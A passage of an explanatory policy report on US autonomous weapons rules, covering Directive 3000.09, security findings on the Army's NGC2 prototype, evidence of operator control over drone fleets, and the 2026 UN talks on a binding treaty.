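Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the military starts using them. Each time, the officials are two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the second-highest-ranking US military officer. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, targets or surroundings change substantially.

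Four kinds of weapon are exempt:

- semi-autonomous weapons;
- weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or massed attack, if an operator supervises them and they select only equipment as targets;
- weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles on operations, on the same two conditions;
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment.

The exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles could matter a great deal for large fleets. A swarm of interceptors guarding a hundred drone boats could choose its own targets without senior review, as long as an operator can intervene in time. The directive does not discuss whether one operator could do that for a hundred boats at once.

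The deputy defence secretary can also waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need". The waiver has no time limit, and the Pentagon does not have to announce it. The separate requirements for testing and legal review still apply.

Outsiders can't tell how strict the review is in practice. According to a 2019 report to Congress cited by Human Rights Watch (2023), no weapon was known to have gone through it, and a Pentagon official later declined to comment on individual weapons. Perhaps few weapons needed the review, or the services avoided building any that did. Experts told Breaking Defense (2023) that the 2023 revision turned a vague process into a clear procedure without adding major new limits. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* warns that a clear procedure may make such weapons easier to develop.

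Pentagon officials sometimes describe the directive as stricter than it is. One told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under Directive 3000.09 a human operator has always been "in the loop". That is accurate if it means that a person activates the weapon, but the directive does not require a person to approve each target, and much of it explains how officials can approve weapons that work without that step.

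### The overdue revision

The 2023 version still seemed to be in force in early December 2026, but its replacement was overdue. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), dated 5 June, President Trump ordered an update within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) was still discussing what the update should contain on 24 July, and no new version appears to have become public since.

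An unpublished revision of the directive is possible. In April the Pentagon revised its doctrine on choosing targets without disclosing it, according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report. The new doctrine describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Operators of such systems would veto actions instead of approving them. A Pentagon official replied that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, which describes present practice and does not rule out the systems the doctrine describes.

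Senator Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth a week after Trump's order. He worried that a hurried update might shorten testing or reduce operators' ability to exercise judgment, and asked what the Pentagon would do to limit the risk. Annual review is reasonable for a technology that changes this quickly, but a weapon can take several years to develop, so its designers may have to meet three or four versions of the rule.

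### The Army's memo on its own command software

In July 2025 the US Army gave Anduril and its partners, including Palantir and Microsoft, about $100 million to build a prototype of Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2). The system shares data between soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders, and troops use it on wireless tablets, according to The Defense Post. Inside Defense's *Army hands Anduril $100 million OTA for NGC2 prototype* reports that the team had 11 months to deliver it.

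Seven weeks after the Army announced the award, its chief technology officer, Gabriele Chiulli, signed a memo on the prototype's security. The memo found "critical deficiencies in fundamental security controls, processes, and governance" (Pomerleau, *Army says it’s mitigated ‘critical’ cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*) and advised the Army to treat the system as a "very high risk" (Reuters, via BNN Bloomberg, 2025).

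Particle.news' *Army Memo Calls NGC2 Prototype ‘Very High Risk’*, a short news summary, lists three main findings. Any authorised user could see all the data, regardless of their job. The system kept no record of what users did. Several applications from outside companies contained high-severity flaws. Together, these weaknesses could have let an enemy stay inside the system undetected.

The missing record makes the other two problems worse. If someone stole a login that opens everything, the Army couldn't tell what the thief had read or changed, so it would have to treat all the data as suspect. DJI also made the mistake of allowing unrestricted access with its robot vacuums.

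Anduril replied that the memo described an outdated state of the system, according to Stone (2025), in *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system very high risk*. Palantir said nobody had found a vulnerability in its own platform. Both replies can be true, because the memo covered an early prototype that contained software from many companies. The Army's chief information officer, Leo Garciga, said developers had resolved most of the problems within days or weeks and one application still needed work.

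It is somewhat reassuring that the Army looked for weaknesses early, when they were easier to fix and no one was using the prototype in battle. The reported repairs are also believable, since engineers can switch on logging and restrict accounts fairly quickly. But the claims about these repairs come from the companies and the Army office responsible for the system, and no independent retest appears to be public. By 2026 the Army was preparing to move NGC2 from prototype to production, according to ExecutiveGov.

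The memo assessed software that people use to share information and plan, not a fleet of drones, and nothing in the public accounts shows that an intruder could have steered a drone. But NGC2 includes Anduril's Lattice, which the company has also used to direct uncrewed aircraft. If such a system sends orders to drones, weak control over who can use it could let unauthorized users command them.

### What would count as proof of control

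A commander who claims to control 100,000 drones should be able to show evidence, and the memo's findings suggest what to ask for first.

For every order, the owner needs a record of who gave it, when, exactly what it said and which devices accepted it. This takes little storage. If 100,000 drones each receive ten orders a day and each entry takes 500 bytes, the record grows by 500 megabytes a day. To keep operators from altering entries about themselves, the owner should immediately send copies to a computer they can't alter. Each operator also needs a separate login, or the record will show only that "station 4" gave the order.

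An auditor could then choose 50 drone movements at random and trace each back to a person. Comparing the central record with the drones' own logs would reveal an intruder who bypassed the control station, because some drones would have acted on orders that the station never sent.

Remote attestation lets the owner check which software each device runs, which a list of updates sent cannot show. A protected chip in the device calculates a short digest of the software as it starts. The owner sends the device a random number, and the chip signs the number and the digest together. The owner then compares the digest with those of approved versions. Because the number is new each time, an infected device cannot replay an answer from before it was infected.

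Suppose 97,000 of the 100,000 drones report the approved version, 1,000 report an older one and 2,000 do not answer. The 1,000 need an update, but the 2,000 are more worrying because they may be broken, switched off or in enemy hands. Even a correct digest shows only which software the drone loaded. The digest would have been correct on every Unitree robot with the shared Bluetooth key, and it may stay correct if an intruder takes over the running program.

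Pentagon rules that took effect in September 2026 cover an earlier stage, software development. Developers who use AI tools must record which models and versions were used to write or test their software, and include this record in a package of evidence, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. The record helps trace a flaw to its source, but it does not show what software is running on a deployed drone.

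A report of a security test tells readers little unless it gives the software version, how long the attackers had, what access they started with, whether they could jam the links, and what they reached. HACMS met much of this standard when it gave hackers the source code and administrator rights on board. In a test of a fleet, the attackers should also get one captured drone and one stolen operator login, because the owner will eventually lose both.

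The same attackers then need to attack the system again after the repairs. In 2018 the GAO described a weapon whose developers had corrected only one of the 20 weaknesses found in an earlier assessment. Programme officials had identified a solution but had not implemented it.

The owner can test whether the stop order works by sending it to randomly chosen drones during normal operations and counting how many stop. If they all do, a simple calculation gives an upper limit on the failure rate at 95% confidence.

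| Drones tested, all of which stopped | Failure rate could still be as high as | Drones that might not stop, out of 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 26,000 |
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |

A demonstration with ten drones therefore proves very little about a large fleet. Even 3,000 successes prove little about jamming if all 3,000 drones had a clear signal. The drill has to include drones behind hills, under jamming and halfway through an update.

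The time drones take to stop also matters, and an average can hide the slowest ones. Suppose two thirds of the fleet receives the order and stops within seconds. The other third lost contact at random moments during the last half hour, and each of those drones may operate for 30 minutes after its last contact. The average drone stops after about five minutes, but the last ones keep flying for nearly 30. The owner should report how long the last drone took to stop.

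### How often the evidence exists

No public source appears to count how many US drone fleets have passed a stop drill or can prove what software they run. The closest recent evidence is a GAO report of 14 October 2026 on military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says the auditors surveyed ten officials, each involved with a different one of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Some of the ten projects identify targets automatically, while others process surveillance or help with decisions.

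| Finding | Officials, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| The team had identified risks in operational use | 6 |
| The project's requirements did not match the Pentagon's responsible-AI tenets | 4 |
| The official did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment | 3 |

The tenets come from a 2021 memo and are guidance rather than rules. Finding risks is a good sign, since a team that finds none may not have looked. The answers about monitoring are more troubling because Directive 3000.09 requires weapons to be monitored. However, some of these projects were at an early stage, and not all were weapons.

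Ten answers support only a very rough estimate. Even if the GAO had picked the projects at random, three in ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The staffing finding is a direct count. The Pentagon had authorised ten positions in the office that helps manage education on the tenets, but only three were filled in February 2026.

In 2018, the GAO reported worse results from a broader set of security tests. Pentagon testers had routinely found serious cyber weaknesses in nearly all the weapons under development that they tested between 2012 and 2017. Newer weapons may well be better, which is a reason to publish newer test results.

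Recent orders mainly prioritise speed. On 28 September 2026 Hegseth told the services to stop repeating safety reviews of counter-drone weapons that another service had already cleared, unless a material change created a new risk. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, legal reviews should take ten days, and officials will issue interim approvals when tests indicate low or manageable risk. Reusing a good test is sensible, but recognising a material change is difficult. A small software update can alter how a weapon behaves, and the service that wants to skip the review has a reason to call the change minor.

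### "Appropriate judgment" and "meaningful control"

Many governments and campaigners outside the United States prefer another standard, "meaningful human control", which also has no agreed definition. Its supporters usually take it to mean that a person understands what the weapon will do, limits where, when and against what it may act, and can intervene while it operates.

The American wording is looser about when a person must use judgment. A commander can study the area, set the limits and launch a drone that nobody can contact again, and the Pentagon may accept this as appropriate. Under stricter readings of meaningful control, the loss of contact is itself a problem. The table applies both standards to five cases, and its last column is an estimate because the answer depends on whose definition is used.

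| Case | Under Directive 3000.09 | Meaningful human control? |
|---|---|---|
| A pilot steers a drone to its target through a fibre-optic cable | Probably outside the directive, as a hand-guided munition | Yes |
| A pilot marks a truck, and the drone flies the last ten seconds alone | Semi-autonomous, no senior review | Probably |
| A ship's system shoots down incoming drones while the crew can stop it | Autonomous, but exempt from senior review | Probably |
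| A drone without a link attacks any armoured vehicle in a box for 20 minutes | Autonomous, needs senior review | Disputed |
| A drone looks for people who match a description and attacks them | Autonomous, needs senior review, but not forbidden | No, for most supporters of the standard |

The two standards agree on most weapons now in use and differ on the last two rows. Under the American rule, senior officials decide on those weapons case by case, whereas campaigners want a fixed limit that no official can waive. Deciding case by case lets officials consider whether a weapon would be used in an empty desert or a crowded town, but outsiders cannot check the decisions because the Pentagon does not publish them.

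Neither phrase helps much if it describes only the design of one weapon. A control panel that gives an operator excellent control of one drone may give almost none over 100, when a new decision arrives every six seconds. "Meaningful" is the more demanding word because it leads people to ask what the operator had time to examine. A stricter rule would specify how much time an operator must have for each decision and how many machines one operator may supervise.

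### The UN talks after November 2026

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 member states. Its protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 and ended without a decision to negotiate a binding treaty.

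Members instead gave a group of government experts two years to develop an "instrument" and recommend whether it should be binding, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). UN disarmament chief Izumi Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement", though UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The experts had already agreed on possible elements of an instrument but had left its legal status open, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

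Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and Mexico, had proposed formal negotiations. The convention works by consensus, so a single objection can stop a proposal. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's objections to the procedure also led to several formal meetings being cancelled that week. LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) reports that Ukraine, which uses more drones than almost any other country, was among those that supported or were open to a new protocol.

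Supporters of a binding treaty start from the weakness of national rules. The Pentagon can in theory rewrite Directive 3000.09 in 90 days, and the directive binds only the Pentagon. The laws of war already require attackers to distinguish civilians from fighters and avoid disproportionate harm, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) argues that commanders struggle to do this if they can't predict what a weapon will attack. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with limits on the rest. The UN human rights office adds that autonomous weapons that target people could reach armed groups and criminals more easily without a ban.

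Opponents reply that existing law is enough and that a treaty would mainly restrain the countries that obey it. Some US military leaders have said that the United States may have to build such weapons if its rivals do, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Some Ukrainian drone makers make the same argument about rivals. A broad ban could also cover defences that protect a ship's crew from dozens of incoming missiles, although most proposals try to allow for these by banning some weapons and only regulating others.

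Verification is the hardest objection to answer. An inspector can count missiles, but a drone that waits for an operator to choose its target may look identical to one that chooses for itself, and a software update can turn one into the other overnight. Records of orders and proof of installed software could solve the technical problem, but few armies would let a rival inspect them because they would reveal how to defeat the fleet.

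This weakens the case for a treaty but doesn't defeat it. Compliance with the laws of war is also hard to verify, yet those laws still shape how armies train, what companies agree to build and what courts can punish. A ban on weapons that target people may also be easier to investigate than a general requirement for human control, because the victims and recovered drones are evidence. Such a ban would do less to settle how much control an operator needs over a thousand drones that attack vehicles.

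Supporters could leave the convention and write a treaty among themselves, as governments did for landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. There are probably enough of them to do it. The ICRC points to an October 2026 resolution in a General Assembly committee, in which 163 states called for negotiations. But the United States, Russia and China joined neither of the earlier treaties, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states began to leave the landmine treaty because of the threat from Russia. If supporters stay in the convention, any of its 128 members can block a binding protocol in 2028 as well.
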